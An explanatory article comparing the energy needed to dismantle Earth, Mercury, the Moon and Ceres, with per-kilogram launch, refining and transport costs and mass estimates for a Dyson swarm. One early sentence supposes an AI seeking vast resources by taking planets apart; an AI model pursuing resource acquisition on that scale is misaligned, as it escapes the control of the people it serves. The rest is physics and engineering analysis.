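# The energy cost of taking apart Earth, compared with Mercury, the Moon and the asteroids

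## What is gravitational binding energy, and how large is it for Earth?

Gravitational binding energy is the least energy needed to move all the parts of a body infinitely far apart against the body's own gravity. Earth's is about 2.5 × 10³² joules, or what the Sun radiates in seven and a half days. Mercury's is more than a hundred times smaller, the Moon's about two thousand times smaller, and that of Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, about three million times smaller.

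Geophysicists calculate planets' binding energies because they depend on how mass is arranged inside a planet, which helps in choosing between models of the interior. The same figures appear in more speculative discussions of what a far larger industry than today's, or an AI seeking vast resources, would do with the planets. Binding energy is a natural starting point for working out which body in the Solar System would be easiest to take apart for its matter, but it gives only part of the answer.

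The usual reason for wanting so much matter is to build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors that orbit the Sun and together catch much of its light. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who discussed artificial structures around stars in 1960. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015), a paper on what dead civilisations might look like through a telescope, treats the ability to unbind a planet as something the builders would need in order to get material for the collectors.

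Plans for a swarm also depend on two hypothetical technologies. A mass driver is an electromagnetic track that accelerates a load into space, using electricity instead of rocket fuel. Self-replicating industry consists of machines that can build more machines like themselves, so capacity doubles repeatedly. Stevens and colleagues define a self-replicator strictly, as an engineered system that makes exact copies of itself where resources are limited. A mining operation on Mercury could work without any single machine copying itself, provided the whole collection of diggers, smelters, factories and launchers could produce a second collection like it.

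### Taking a sphere apart, shell by shell

The simplest case is a ball of uniform density. Its binding energy is easiest to calculate by removing thin shells from the outside in, sending each to infinity before starting on the next. Newton proved that a spherical body pulls on anything outside it as though all its mass were at the centre, and that a hollow spherical shell exerts no net pull on anything inside it. So each new shell is pulled only by the ball beneath it, and the shells already removed can be ignored. Removing the pieces in another order would make the calculation harder but give the same total, because the work done against gravity depends only on where the pieces start and end.

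Call the density ρ, the full radius R and the gravitational constant G. Suppose the peeling has got down to some smaller radius r. The mass still there is

m = (4/3)πρr³

and the next shell, of thickness dr, has mass

dm = 4πρr² dr.

Lifting that shell from r to infinity costs Gm dm/r, which works out as (16/3)π²Gρ²r⁴ dr. Adding up all the shells, from the centre to the surface, gives

U = (16/15)π²Gρ²R⁵.

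The density of a uniform ball is its mass M divided by its volume, so ρ = 3M/(4πR³). Putting that in leaves the standard formula:

U = 3GM²/5R.

If every kilogram took as much energy to remove as the first one off the surface, the total would be GM²/R. The fraction 3/5 appears because the remaining ball pulls less on each new shell, so later kilograms take less energy to remove, and the last few at the centre take almost none.

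Binding energy can also be derived by assembling the planet instead of taking it apart. *Gravitational potential energy of the earth* (Rubincam, 1979) brings matter in from infinity and adds it shell by shell, which is roughly how Earth formed. The energy released during assembly equals the energy needed to take the planet apart again. Scientific American's *How Much Energy Would It Take to Blow Earth to Smithereens?* makes the same point about stars, which heat up as the gas clouds that form them collapse.

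Building solar collectors doesn't require moving material infinitely far from Earth, but stopping sooner saves little energy. Earth's gravity dominates the Sun's out to about 1.5 million km, and lifting a kilogram that far takes more than 99% of the energy needed to move it infinitely far away.

For a uniform ball with Earth's mass of 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg and mean radius of 6,371 km, the formula gives 2.24 × 10³² J.

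### Why Earth's core raises the figure

Earth's density rises from about 2.7 g/cm³ in surface rock to about 13 g/cm³ at the centre, with a mean of 5.5 g/cm³. This concentration of mass toward the centre makes Earth harder to pull apart than a uniform sphere of the same mass and radius.

Earth's iron core makes the planet harder to take apart than a uniform planet of the same mass and radius. If the iron in a uniform Earth sank to the centre, it would release gravitational energy, and taking the planet apart afterwards would require that much more energy. Removing the planet layer by layer shows why. The first layer takes the same energy per kilogram in both cases, because that energy depends only on the planet's total mass and the distance to its centre. But the real Earth's outer rock is lighter, so removing it leaves more mass behind to pull on the next layer. At half the original radius,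 a uniform Earth would have an eighth of its mass left, while the real one would still have about a quarter.

In *Estimation of the Potential Gravitational Energy of the Earth* (2008), Marchenko and Zayats calculated Earth's binding energy for different density models. A uniform Earth gives 2.2425 × 10³² J, while a uniform core and a uniform mantle give 2.4401 × 10³² J. The full density profile gives 2.4884 × 10³² J, with an estimated error of 0.0025 × 10³² J. Modelling the core and mantle separately therefore accounts for about four fifths of the increase from the uniform model to the full profile.

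That profile is the Preliminary Reference Earth Model, a standard 1981 description of how density and other properties vary with depth, based largely on the travel times of earthquake waves. Murgatroyd, Mott and colleagues (2021), in *A PREMium Model*, added up its densities and recovered Earth's mass to within 0.01%. This is reassuring, but a uniform ball of the right mean density would pass the same test. Marchenko and Zayats provide better evidence. They also tried four quite different smooth density curves, each fitted to Earth's mass and to its moment of inertia (a measure of how far the mass lies from the axis of rotation). The resulting binding energies fell between 2.47 and 2.51 × 10³² J, so the finer details of the interior hardly affect the result once those two quantities are right.

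Earth's slight flattening at the poles also has little effect, changing the energy by about 4.5 × 10²⁷ J, or roughly 0.002%, in the same calculation. Rubincam found that the largest-scale part of the uneven distribution of rock in the crust and mantle contributes at most 2.77 × 10²² J, which is negligible by comparison.

The correction changes the 3/5 in the formula to almost exactly 2/3. This raises the figure for Earth by about 2.5 × 10³¹ J, enough to take Mercury apart nearly fourteen times.

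### Earth, Mercury, the Moon and Ceres

The table uses the corrected value for Earth and the formula 3GM²/5R, which assumes uniform density, for the other three bodies. The last column divides each energy by the Sun's output of 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts.

| Body | Mass (kg) | Mean radius (km) | Binding energy (J) | Time the Sun takes to emit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 5.97 × 10²⁴ | 6,371 | 2.49 × 10³² | 7.5 days |
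| Mercury | 3.30 × 10²³ | 2,440 | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 78 minutes |
| Moon | 7.35 × 10²² | 1,737 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 5 minutes |
| Ceres | 9.38 × 10²⁰ | 470 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | a fifth of a second |

Published comparisons for Earth agree with this, allowing for rounding. Stevens and colleagues give "several days" of sunlight. Scientific American gives a sixtieth of the Sun's yearly output, or about six days, because it uses the uniform-density formula and rounds the result down to 2 × 10³² J.

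On these figures, Earth takes about 140 times as much energy to take apart as Mercury. This ratio is slightly too high because Earth's figure includes the effect of its core, while Mercury's does not include the effect of its large iron core. EclipseWise's *Mercury Fact Sheet* lists almost the same moment of inertia, relative to size and mass, for the two planets: 0.33 for Mercury and 0.3308 for Earth, compared with 0.4 for a uniform ball. Planets with the same value can have different interiors, so it doesn't determine Mercury's binding energy exactly. But if accounting for the core raises Mercury's figure by about the same proportion as Earth's, Mercury's binding energy is nearer 2.0 × 10³⁰ J and the ratio drops to about 125.

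The last column shows how large each binding energy is, not how long disassembly would take, because nobody could use the Sun's whole output without already having something like a Dyson swarm. At the 1,368 watts per square metre that EclipseWise lists, all the sunlight falling on Earth would take about 45 million years to add up to Earth's binding energy. Mercury is much smaller but much closer to the Sun, and it happens to receive almost the same total power. It needs far less energy to take apart, so its own sunlight would supply that energy in about 330,000 years. That is still far too slow to be practical, which is why the plans begin with a small industry that builds more collectors and uses their power to build more again.

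Most of the spread in the table comes from the radius. In terms of density, the binding energy is U = (16/15)π²Gρ²R⁵, so it grows as the fifth power of the radius when density stays the same. Three of those powers come from the extra material in a bigger ball, and the other two come from each piece sitting deeper in a stronger gravitational field. Doubling the radius therefore gives eight times the mass and thirty-two times the binding energy.

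Mercury and Earth make a good test of this, because their mean densities differ by less than 2%. Earth's radius is 2.61 times Mercury's, and 2.61 to the fifth power is about 121. The small difference in density brings that to the uniform-ball ratio of 125. For the Moon the radius alone would give a factor of about 660, and the Moon's lighter rock raises it to 1,800. (The two thousand mentioned at the start includes Earth's core.)

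The same rule means that matter takes much less energy to separate when it is in small bodies. Eight equal bodies of half the radius contain as much material as the one large body, yet unbinding all eight takes a quarter of the energy. For small asteroids, gravity is almost negligible. An asteroid 2 km across with the density of Ceres has a binding energy of about 3.3 × 10¹² J, which a one-gigawatt power station supplies in under an hour.

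Ceres has a tiny binding energy partly because it has so little mass, about 1/350 of Mercury's, so the totals alone don't show that the asteroids are the best place to dig. A fair comparison has to divide by mass, and binding energy per kilogram varies much less between the bodies than total binding energy does.

### Taking only part of a planet

A builder might not want the whole of a body. Suppose it strips an outer fraction α of the mass from a uniform ball and leaves the rest alone. What remains is a smaller ball of the same density, with mass (1 − α)M and radius R(1 − α)^(1/3). Putting these into 3GM²/5R shows that the remaining ball has a binding energy of (1 − α)^(5/3) times the original. The energy spent on the stripped part is the difference:

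cost = U × [1 − (1 − α)^(5/3)].

For small amounts, this is close to five thirds of α. Removing 1% of the mass takes about 1.7% of the total energy, and removing 10% takes about 16%. The energy needed per kilogram falls as the planet shrinks, so the first half of the mass takes 68% of the total, while the innermost tenth takes only about 2%.

For Earth the formula needs a small adjustment, because the dense core raises the total binding energy without changing the energy needed to remove the outermost material. Removing the first 1% of Earth's mass takes 3.7 × 10³⁰ joules, about 1.5% of the corrected total. On a uniform Earth, that 1% would be a layer 21 km deep with less mass than the Moon. Removing it would take about twice the energy of dismantling all of Mercury, which would yield more than five times as much material.

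So a builder would get material from the first kilogram removed and could stop at any point. It would need the full 2.5 × 10³² J only to take apart all of Earth. Removing the first kilogram from Earth's surface takes about seven times as much energy as removing the first from Mercury's, a much smaller gap than the one between the totals.

### What the figure leaves out

Binding energy is the minimum energy needed to overcome a body's own gravity. The formula 3GM²/5R does not include the energy needed to break rock, separate the metals and turn them into working equipment. On a small body, where gravity is weak, this processing could easily take more energy than overcoming gravity.

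Launching also wastes energy. A mass driver that turned half its electricity into motion would need twice the minimum energy, and any load launched faster than necessary would carry away extra energy. On a planet with an atmosphere, some energy is also lost to drag.

The table's figure for the Moon covers only the energy needed to separate its pieces from one another, which leaves them orbiting Earth. Freeing them from Earth as well takes about another 3.8 × 10²⁸ J, nearly a third of the Moon's own binding energy. Matter lifted off Mercury likewise stays on roughly Mercury's orbit around the Sun, moving at about 48 km/s, while Earth moves at about 30 km/s. This hardly matters for collectors meant to orbit near Mercury, but sending material to another part of the Solar System can take far more energy than lifting it off Mercury did.

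The formula also gives the same energy whether a planet is dismantled in a decade or over a million years. Working faster means shedding waste heat at a far higher rate, however, and the surface the machines stand on can radiate only a limited amount of heat before it becomes too hot for them to work.

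## What does a kilogram cost from each body?

Lifting a kilogram from Earth's surface and out of the planet's gravity takes 63 megajoules (MJ), about the heat from burning two litres of petrol. It takes 9.0 MJ from Mercury, 2.8 MJ from the Moon and 0.13 MJ from Ceres. This lift energy per kilogram is half the square of the escape speed, which equals GM/R for a body of mass M and radius R.

Lift energy applies only to material on the surface of a complete body, since deeper layers take less energy to remove once the layers above them are gone. Dividing a body's binding energy by its mass gives the average energy per kilogram, which is three fifths of the surface figure for a uniform ball and two thirds for Earth.

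| Body | Escape speed (km/s) | Lift energy at the surface (MJ/kg) | Average over the whole body (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 11.2 | 63 | 42 |
| Mercury | 4.25 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Moon | 2.38 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Ceres | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Taking apart Earth takes 140 times as much energy as taking apart Mercury, and a factor of 18 comes from Earth's greater mass. Per kilogram, Earth takes less than eight times as much energy on average and about seven times as much at the surface. The surface figure matters for a builder who wants a fixed tonnage and doesn't care whether a planet is completely taken apart.

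On an asteroid 2 km across with the density of Ceres, the lift energy is about 0.6 joules per kilogram, the same as the energy needed to raise a kilogram six centimetres on Earth.

### Refining the rock

Rock is about two fifths oxygen by mass, and separating the oxygen from the metals and silicon takes roughly the same energy wherever the rock came from. *Autonomous Robot Swarms for Off-World Construction and Resource Mining* (Thangavelautham, 2019) models a lunar base that exports water and metals, using 25 MJ for a kilogram of low-grade steel, 120 MJ for titanium and 138 MJ for aluminium. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) gives a lower figure for aluminium, 80 MJ/kg for a simple electrolysis process, which is still more than the energy needed to lift the metal off Earth.

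Solar cells also need silicon. The chemical minimum for splitting quartz into silicon and oxygen is 0.91 MJ per mole of quartz, or 32 MJ per kilogram of silicon. The minimums for aluminium and iron are 31 MJ/kg and about 7 MJ/kg, so the practical figures for those two metals are roughly three to four times as high. Solar-grade silicon probably takes a larger multiple of its minimum. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, describes the usual route, which is to heat quartz with carbon, purify the crude silicon, grow it into crystals under an inert gas, slice the crystals into wafers, and add traces of other elements.

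Rougher processing takes less energy. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Comparisons* (2016) estimates that melting rock and driving off its oxygen takes about 30 MJ per kilogram of oxygen. If the rock loses 30% of its mass as oxygen, that is 9 MJ per kilogram of rock, the same as Mercury's lift energy. But the product is a mixed melt of iron, silicon and other elements that still need to be separated.

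Earth is the only one of these bodies where lifting a kilogram of steel takes more energy than making it, even though steel takes the least energy to make of these metals. Making that kilogram takes nearly three times as much energy as lifting it off Mercury, nine times as much as lifting it off the Moon, and almost two hundred times as much as lifting it off Ceres.

Digging hardly registers. In Thangavelautham's model, digging and hauling the ore for titanium and steel uses less than a kilojoule per kilogram of metal, though the machines there scoop up loose material, and solid rock would take more. Refining accounts for 86.6% of the lunar base's daily energy and the mass driver for 10.9%. (The paper's introduction has 77% and 19%, a discrepancy that doesn't change the order.)

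The energy needed per kilogram also depends on the type of rock. Mercury is about 70% metal, mostly iron, but nearly all the iron is in the core. Smith lists the crust as 29% silicon, 10% magnesium, 7% aluminium and only 1% iron. So the first material out of Mercury would take a lot of energy to refine, and the iron, which takes less, would come later. Some asteroids contain iron and nickel already in metallic form, which would save most of the smelting.

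### Rockets, mass drivers and air

Thangavelautham's mass driver uses about 9 MJ for every kilogram exported from the Moon, three times the lift energy, because it wastes half its electricity and each load travels in a container half as heavy as its contents. With the same losses and containers, launching from Mercury would take 27 MJ/kg, slightly more than making steel, and launching from Ceres would take less than 0.5 MJ/kg. Launching therefore starts to take as much energy as refining on bodies about the size of Mercury.

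Rockets have a different problem. A rocket must accelerate the propellant it has not yet burned, so the propellant needed grows exponentially with the change in speed:

starting mass / final mass = exp(change in speed / exhaust speed).

Shubov takes 4.22 km/s as the best exhaust speed for a storable chemical propellant. At that speed, and ignoring the tanks and engines, bringing one kilogram to escape speed takes 0.13 kg of propellant on Ceres, 0.76 kg on the Moon, 1.7 kg on Mercury and 13 kg on Earth. Real rockets need more because gravity also slows them during the climb. Palaszewski's NASA study, *Solar System Exploration Augmented by Lunar and Outer Planet Resource Utilization*, adds 19% to the speed change for a flight from Mercury's surface to a low orbit.

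A rocket leaving Earth needs about 118 MJ of exhaust energy per kilogram of cargo, less than twice the lift energy. That is manageable, but the supply of propellant is too small for bulk work. Shubov cites an estimate of at least nine billion tonnes of ice in Mercury's polar craters. Split into hydrogen and oxygen and burned at about the same exhaust speed, nine billion tonnes would lift about five billion tonnes of cargo, or one part in sixty billion of Mercury's mass.

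A mass driver stays on the ground and accelerates only the load and its carrier. Electromagnetic launchers with superconducting coils could in theory approach perfect efficiency, according to Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) in *Eternity in six hours*, a paper on how a civilisation could spread between galaxies. They assume 50% for their own launch system. Thangavelautham's track is 10 km long, so the load has to accelerate at about 30 g to leave the Moon. At the same acceleration, a track on Mercury would have to be 30 km long, and one on Earth 210 km.

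Earth's air is a bigger obstacle than the length of the track. The Moon, Mercury and Ceres have practically no atmosphere, so a load can leave a track on the surface at full speed. On Earth, about ten tonnes of air lie above each square metre at sea level. Shubov describes one proposed solution, a 130 km vacuum tube with its mouth on a 6 km mountain or hanging from balloons at 10 km. Streamlined 40-tonne vehicles would leave the tube at 8.9 km/s and use a small rocket to reach orbit. The system could launch an estimated 150,000 tonnes of payload a year.

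Earth's atmosphere would be a problem mostly at the start of dismantling the whole planet. It has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁸ kg, and lifting it off Earth would take around a millionth of the planet's binding energy.

### Moving material toward or away from the Sun

A kilogram that escapes Earth still orbits the Sun. Its orbital energy per kilogram is −GM/2a for a circular orbit of radius a, where M is now the Sun's mass. This is −444 MJ/kg at one astronomical unit (AU), Earth's average distance from the Sun, and −1,146 MJ/kg at Mercury's distance. The difference is about 700 MJ/kg, more than ten times Earth's lift energy.

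Material going from Mercury out to Earth's orbit has to gain those 700 MJ, and material going the other way has to lose them, which is also difficult. A kilogram released near Earth keeps Earth's sideways motion, so it doesn't fall into the Sun. The usual two-step transfer to Mercury's orbit begins by slowing it by 7.5 km/s. It then falls inward for about three and a half months, speeding up as it goes, and arrives at 57 km/s. A circular orbit there requires only 48 km/s, so it has to be slowed again.

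Slowing the load at the start takes about 28 MJ/kg, which a mass driver on the Moon could supply by launching it faster. Losing the remaining 9.6 km/s on arrival is harder because Mercury has no atmosphere to brake in. A chemical rocket would have to carry nearly nine kilograms of propellant on the trip for every kilogram delivered. Machinery at the destination might catch the load and recover some of its energy as electricity, but it would be very hard to build for such speeds.

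A crewed return trip to Mercury requires a lot of propellant. Palaszewski estimates that, even without landing, a chemically powered ship would need a mass of 17,000 to 27,000 tonnes when it left low Earth orbit. Nuclear-heated engines, which have a faster exhaust, would reduce this to around 2,000 tonnes. Spacecraft can also lose speed by flying past planets. Smith gives the example of BepiColombo, a European and Japanese mission launched in 2018, whose route to Mercury included nine flybys and was planned to take seven years.

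Electric thrusters save propellant but use a lot of energy. Shubov lists a lithium thruster with an exhaust speed of 44 km/s and an efficiency of 55%. With this thruster, moving a kilogram of cargo in a slow spiral from Earth's orbit to Mercury's would take about half a kilogram of propellant and about 900 MJ of electricity. Electric thrusters can't replace the mass driver because they are too weak to lift anything off a planet. A typical Hall thruster (a common electric type) produces about a tenth of a newton of thrust, while a kilogram on Mercury weighs 3.7 newtons.

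A solar sail is a large, thin mirror pushed by the light that bounces off it, so it needs neither propellant nor electricity for thrust. If it tilts so that the reflected light goes forward along its orbit, the push slows it and it spirals inward, while tilting it the other way makes it spiral outward. The push is tiny. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026), a paper on searching lunar soil for dust from alien industry, calculates that sunlight's push balances the Sun's gravity on a sheet of about 0.8 grams per square metre.

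A solar collector weighing several kilograms per square metre would make a very slow sail. At 3.92 kg/m², even a perfect mirror held at the best angle would take about 270 years to spiral from Earth's orbit to Mercury's, and about 1,500 years from Ceres's orbit. Hanging the collector from a much larger sail would shorten the trip in proportion. If sail and collector together came to 40 grams per square metre of sail, the trip from Ceres's orbit would take about 16 years, but each square metre of collector would need about a hundred square metres of sail.

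The asteroids have the same problem. Suriano, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026), in *Asteroid Mining to Sustain a Mars Colony*, treat the asteroids' own gravity as negligible and still find no metal-rich asteroid that their cargo ship could visit and return from on one load of propellant. The ship, modelled on SpaceX's Starship, can change its speed by a total of 6.4 km/s, but most of the round trips from Mars orbit need between 10 and 12.8 km/s. They propose stopping at a second, carbon-rich asteroid and making propellant there. They regard sails and electric propulsion as promising but too futuristic for their purpose.

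### How soon a collector repays its energy

Gravity, refining and sunlight all affect how long a collector must run to generate as much energy as it took to make and launch. Suppose collectors from every body have an areal density of 3.92 kg/m² and turn a third of the sunlight falling on them into useful power. (Both numbers come from Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury.) Suppose also that each collector stays at the same distance from the Sun as the body it came from.

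Armstrong and Sandberg assume that lifting uses a tenth of the available energy, with the rest going to breaking chemical bonds, reprocessing and losses. At 9 MJ/kg for lifting, that leaves 81 MJ/kg for everything else. The figure is an assumption and not a measurement, but it is near the average of 95 MJ/kg for the three metals in Thangavelautham's model. Using 81 MJ/kg for every body leaves only gravity and sunlight to vary:

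payback time = 3.92 × (lift energy + 81 MJ/kg) / (sunlight / 3).

On Mercury, a square metre of collector takes about 353 MJ of energy (3.92 × 90). Sunlight there averages about 9,080 watts per square metre, of which the collector delivers about 3,030, so it produces that 353 MJ in 32 hours.

| Source of the collector | Sunlight (W/m²) | Energy spent (MJ per m²) | Payback time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
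| Mercury | 9,080 | 353 | 1.35 |
| Moon | 1,360 | 329 | 8.4 |
| Earth | 1,360 | 563 | 14 |
| Mars | 586 | 367 | 22 |
| Ceres | 178 | 318 | 62 |

A collector made from Ceres takes the least energy to produce but by far the longest to generate that energy back. The energy spent varies by less than a factor of two across the table, because every row includes 81 MJ/kg for processing and losses, while sunlight varies by a factor of 51. Earth's strong gravity adds to the time, but even without it an Earth-made collector at 1 AU would take about eight days, six times as long as Mercury's.

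The ranking doesn't depend on the exact processing energy. At 25 MJ/kg, enough to make steel, the times fall to half a day for Mercury, 2.8 days for the Moon, 8.8 for Earth and 19 for Ceres. A lighter collector shortens all the times by the same proportion. Ceres would overtake Mercury only if processing took less than about 0.045 MJ/kg on both bodies, roughly enough to warm rock by 50 °C.

Metal asteroids compare better with Mercury, because their material might need less processing. One at Ceres's distance would need no more energy per kilogram than Mercury if turning its metal into finished collectors took at most about 1.8 MJ/kg. Melting iron alone takes over 1 MJ/kg, which leaves very little for rolling, shaping and assembly.

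The benefit of moving asteroid material closer to the Sun depends on how it travels. If sails carried collectors from Ceres to Mercury's distance without using energy, the collectors would recover the energy used to make and launch them in 1.2 days. This is slightly faster than for collectors from Mercury, because both would receive the same sunlight and Ceres has weaker gravity. But the collectors would spend years or decades in transit, and the factories making them would have to run on the weak sunlight at Ceres or another energy source.

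With the electric thrusters described above, the trip from Ceres to Mercury's distance adds about 1,700 MJ/kg and makes the payback time 27 days, even if the two orbits lay in the same plane. That is shorter than if the collectors stayed near Ceres, but twenty times as long as using Mercury. Stopping at Earth's distance would gain almost nothing, because the energy spent on the move would almost exactly offset the extra sunlight.

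### How published comparisons rank the bodies

Armstrong and Sandberg want enough material to surround the Sun with a swarm of solar collectors, and they call Mercury the easiest source. Mercury has plenty of metal, and the collectors can stay at roughly its distance from the Sun. The payback figures also support choosing Mercury.

Smith chooses Mars instead, after comparing the planets on surface gravity, distance from the Sun, composition, temperature, atmosphere and ease of access. Smith rules out the giant planets because they lack a solid surface and get little sunlight, and Venus because its surface is at 738 K under 92 times Earth's atmospheric pressure. Smith prefers Mars to Mercury mainly because Mars is easier to reach, putting the speed change for entering orbit at 2.8 km/s for Mars and 12.6 km/s for Mercury. Mars also has milder temperatures, more iron in its crust and a thin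 atmosphere that helps with landing.

Mars's mean distance from the Sun is 1.52 AU. Smith gives it as 1.88 AU, but 1.88 is the length of the Martian year in Earth years. With the correct distance, a collector near Mars needs about 15 times the area of one near Mercury to gather the same power, not 23 times as Smith calculates. This correction favors Mars, but a second favors Mercury. Lifting a kilogram takes 12.6 MJ from Mars and 9.0 MJ from Mercury. Smith treats the two planets as equally easy to launch from because their surface gravity is almost the same, but lift energy is surface gravity multiplied by radius, and Mars is larger.

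Smith makes a much larger error in arguing against Earth as a source. Smith calculates that about 13,500 square kilometres of perfectly efficient collector at 1 AU would match humanity's power use in 2019, and claims that making it a centimetre thick would lower all the land on Earth by 2.9 metres. The collector's volume would be only 0.135 cubic kilometres, and removing that much material would lower the land by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Earth's gravity and atmosphere are still good reasons to prefer another source.

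The disagreement over Mars and Mercury comes largely from differences in project size. Smith wants a swarm that could supply Earth's present power needs within fifty years of starting construction, so shipping machinery from Earth is a large part of the work. For a swarm around the whole Sun, the first shipments would be a negligible part of the work, and the energy each new collector returns would matter far more.

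Shubov ranks the bodies chronologically. The Moon comes first, because operators on Earth could control machines there and its ice could supply propellant for later voyages. Mercury follows, with factories running on concentrated sunlight. Shubov expects colonies on Mars to use nuclear power, and those in the asteroid belt to use either nuclear or solar. Thangavelautham also favours the Moon as the first exporter, finding that a base on Mars would use more than twice as much energy a day as a similar one on the Moon.

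Project Dyson (2026), a website with a phased plan for a swarm, starts with asteroids instead. It shows little of the supporting calculation, and its ranking is weaker evidence than the others. It acknowledges the main drawback of asteroids, which is that the whole belt has only about 1% of Mercury's mass and may not be enough for a full swarm.

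## How much matter would a Dyson swarm need?

Published estimates of the mass of a swarm around the whole Sun range from about 2 × 10²⁷ kg, the mass of Jupiter, to about 2 × 10²⁰ kg, slightly less than the mass of the asteroid Vesta. The heaviest swarm would require the mass of more than 300 Earths, and the lightest would require less than a tenth of the mass of the asteroid belt. Whether a builder would have any use for Earth's material depends on which end of the range is more accurate.

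A swarm's mass is its total area multiplied by its areal density, the mass of each square metre. Catching all the Sun's light at a distance r means covering a sphere of area 4πr². This area is 2.8 × 10²³ square metres at 1 AU and 4.2 × 10²² at Mercury's distance, nearly seven times less. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, estimates that humanity has so far put about 10⁵ square metres of solar panels into Earth orbit. Areal density varies far more than area, from two tonnes per square metre to less than a gram, mostly because some swarms are meant to house people and others only need to collect light.

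### Dyson's shell of Jupiter

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Dyson asked what a very old civilisation would look like through a telescope. He assumed that its population and industry would grow until they ran out of matter and energy, so he started with Jupiter, the largest supply of matter he thought a civilisation like ours could reach. Spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter would form a layer two to three metres thick, with a mass of about 2,000 kg per square metre. Dyson thought this was enough for comfortable living space and all the machinery for using the sunlight.

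Dyson chose the mass first and calculated the thickness from it. He was asking how much matter a civilisation might eventually use, so his answer is a poor guide to the minimum a swarm would need.

Dyson soon explained that he meant a "loose collection or swarm" of separate objects in orbit, not the solid shell that readers often imagined. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, calculates that a solid shell would buckle under the Sun's gravity unless its material were about a billion times stiffer than any known. Making the shell thicker and less dense doesn't solve this. At 1 AU, a shell 100 km thick with a tenth of the density of water would have more mass than the Sun and buckle under its own gravity. Objects in orbit don't have to hold one another up, so a swarm needs no extra matter for support.

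Dyson estimated that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would need 10³⁷ J, or 800 years of the Sun's output. The uniform-ball formula gives 2.1 × 10³⁶ J, or about 170 years. Jupiter's dense centre would raise that somewhat, and moving the material inward would change its orbital energy by about an eighth of the 2.1 × 10³⁶ J, so Dyson's round figure still looks several times too high. Taking Earth apart would need seven and a half days of the Sun's output.

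Jupiter's composition is a more serious problem. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016), a paper on the search for galaxy-wide civilisations, points out that giant planets are mostly hydrogen and helium, while living space would probably need heavier elements. In most models, these make up very roughly a tenth of Jupiter's mass, which would leave Dyson's shell with about 170 kg per square metre.

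The same paper assumes that a habitat needs around 1,000 kg of matter per square metre, about as much as the wall of a building. Covering the whole sphere at 1 AU with habitats would then take 47 Earths. All the matter in the inner planets and the Moon would cover about 4% of the sphere, which is still 23 million times the surface area of Earth.

### Collectors without inhabitants

Solar collectors can be much thinner than habitats. Wright's 2023 paper gives the example of a shell one centimetre thick at 1 AU, which would need roughly the mass of Earth. That works out at 21 kg per square metre, about the same as a layer of brick one centimetre thick.

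The 3.92 kg per square metre used for the payback times above comes from Armstrong and Sandberg, who got it by dividing the matter they had by the area they wanted to cover. They assumed that half of Mercury could become reflecting surface at Mercury's distance from the Sun:

0.5 × 3.30 × 10²³ kg / 4.21 × 10²² m² = 3.92 kg/m².

Their figure depends on how much of Mercury they assume is used, rather than on a collector design. If they had assumed a quarter of the planet, they would have got 1.96 kg/m². Their original figure is equivalent to half a millimetre of iron, which they call "ample". They expect the real collectors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over stiffer struts.

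An iron film that thin has a mass of about 8 grams per square metre, so covering the whole sphere would take 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg, or a thousandth of Mercury's mass. The struts and the heat engines or solar cells that turn the light into useful power would add to this. Armstrong and Sandberg leave the other half of Mercury for those parts and for waste, so their swarm could need between slightly more than a thousandth of the planet and all of it.

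Bradbury (1999) assumes about 1 kg per square metre for collectors and radiators in *Planetary Dismantlement*, a message to a mailing list. He calls this reasonable but says he still has to design a real radiator. At that density, a full layer around the Sun at Mercury's distance would take about an eighth of Mercury's mass.

Bradbury wanted the swarm to power computers, and he argued that the computers themselves would not need much matter. By his estimate, the Moon or Mercury contains enough to build computers that could use the Sun's entire output, provided it has the right elements. If the whole Moon became computers, each kilogram would have to use about 5 kilowatts, as much as two electric kettles. All that power ends up as heat, and the radiators needed to shed it would require far more matter than the computers.

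A perfect radiator at temperature T gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Getting rid of the Sun's whole output L therefore takes an area of

A = L / σT⁴.

Halving the temperature of the swarm's radiators multiplies the area needed to shed the same heat by sixteen. At 1 kg per square metre, radiators at 400 K would need a mass of 2.6 × 10²³ kg, about four fifths of Mercury's. At 200 K they would need 70% of Earth's mass, and at 100 K more than eleven times Earth's mass.

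Cooler radiators are useful because a cooler computer can do more with the same energy. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the computer's temperature. This minimum is called Landauer's limit. Today's computers release far more heat, but a builder with a star's worth of power might try to get close to the limit.

### The lightest swarm that sunlight allows

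The push that drives a solar sail would also blow away a collector that was too light. At distance r, the push on each square metre facing the Sun is L/(4πr²c), where c is the speed of light. The Sun's gravity pulls the same square metre inward with a force of GMs/r², where M is the Sun's mass and s is the sheet's areal density. The two forces balance when

s = L / (4πGMc) = 0.77 g/m².

The limit is the same near Mercury as near Jupiter because sunlight and gravity weaken at the same rate with distance. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* applies the same balance to dust, and sunlight can push the smallest grains out of the Solar System.

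A sheet at exactly this density would have no net force on it and could hover without orbiting. Anything that orbits must be heavier per square metre. A perfect mirror facing the Sun gets twice the push because it reflects the light, so its limit is about 1.5 g/m². A sheet that radiates most of its waste heat away from the Sun gets a small push back toward it, so it could be slightly lighter.

At 1 AU, a full sphere of absorbing sheets at the limit of 0.77 g/m² would have a mass of about 2.2 × 10²⁰ kg. Wright (2020) compares the thickness to that of the thinnest gold leaf and doubts that such a thin sphere would be much use. Materials that absorb light can be even lighter. He cites opaque metal films tens of nanometres thick, and a ten-nanometre film would have a mass of about 0.1 g/m². But a working collector also needs wiring, cooling and some way to steer, so the practical minimum must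 be well above 0.77 g/m², though nobody knows by how much.

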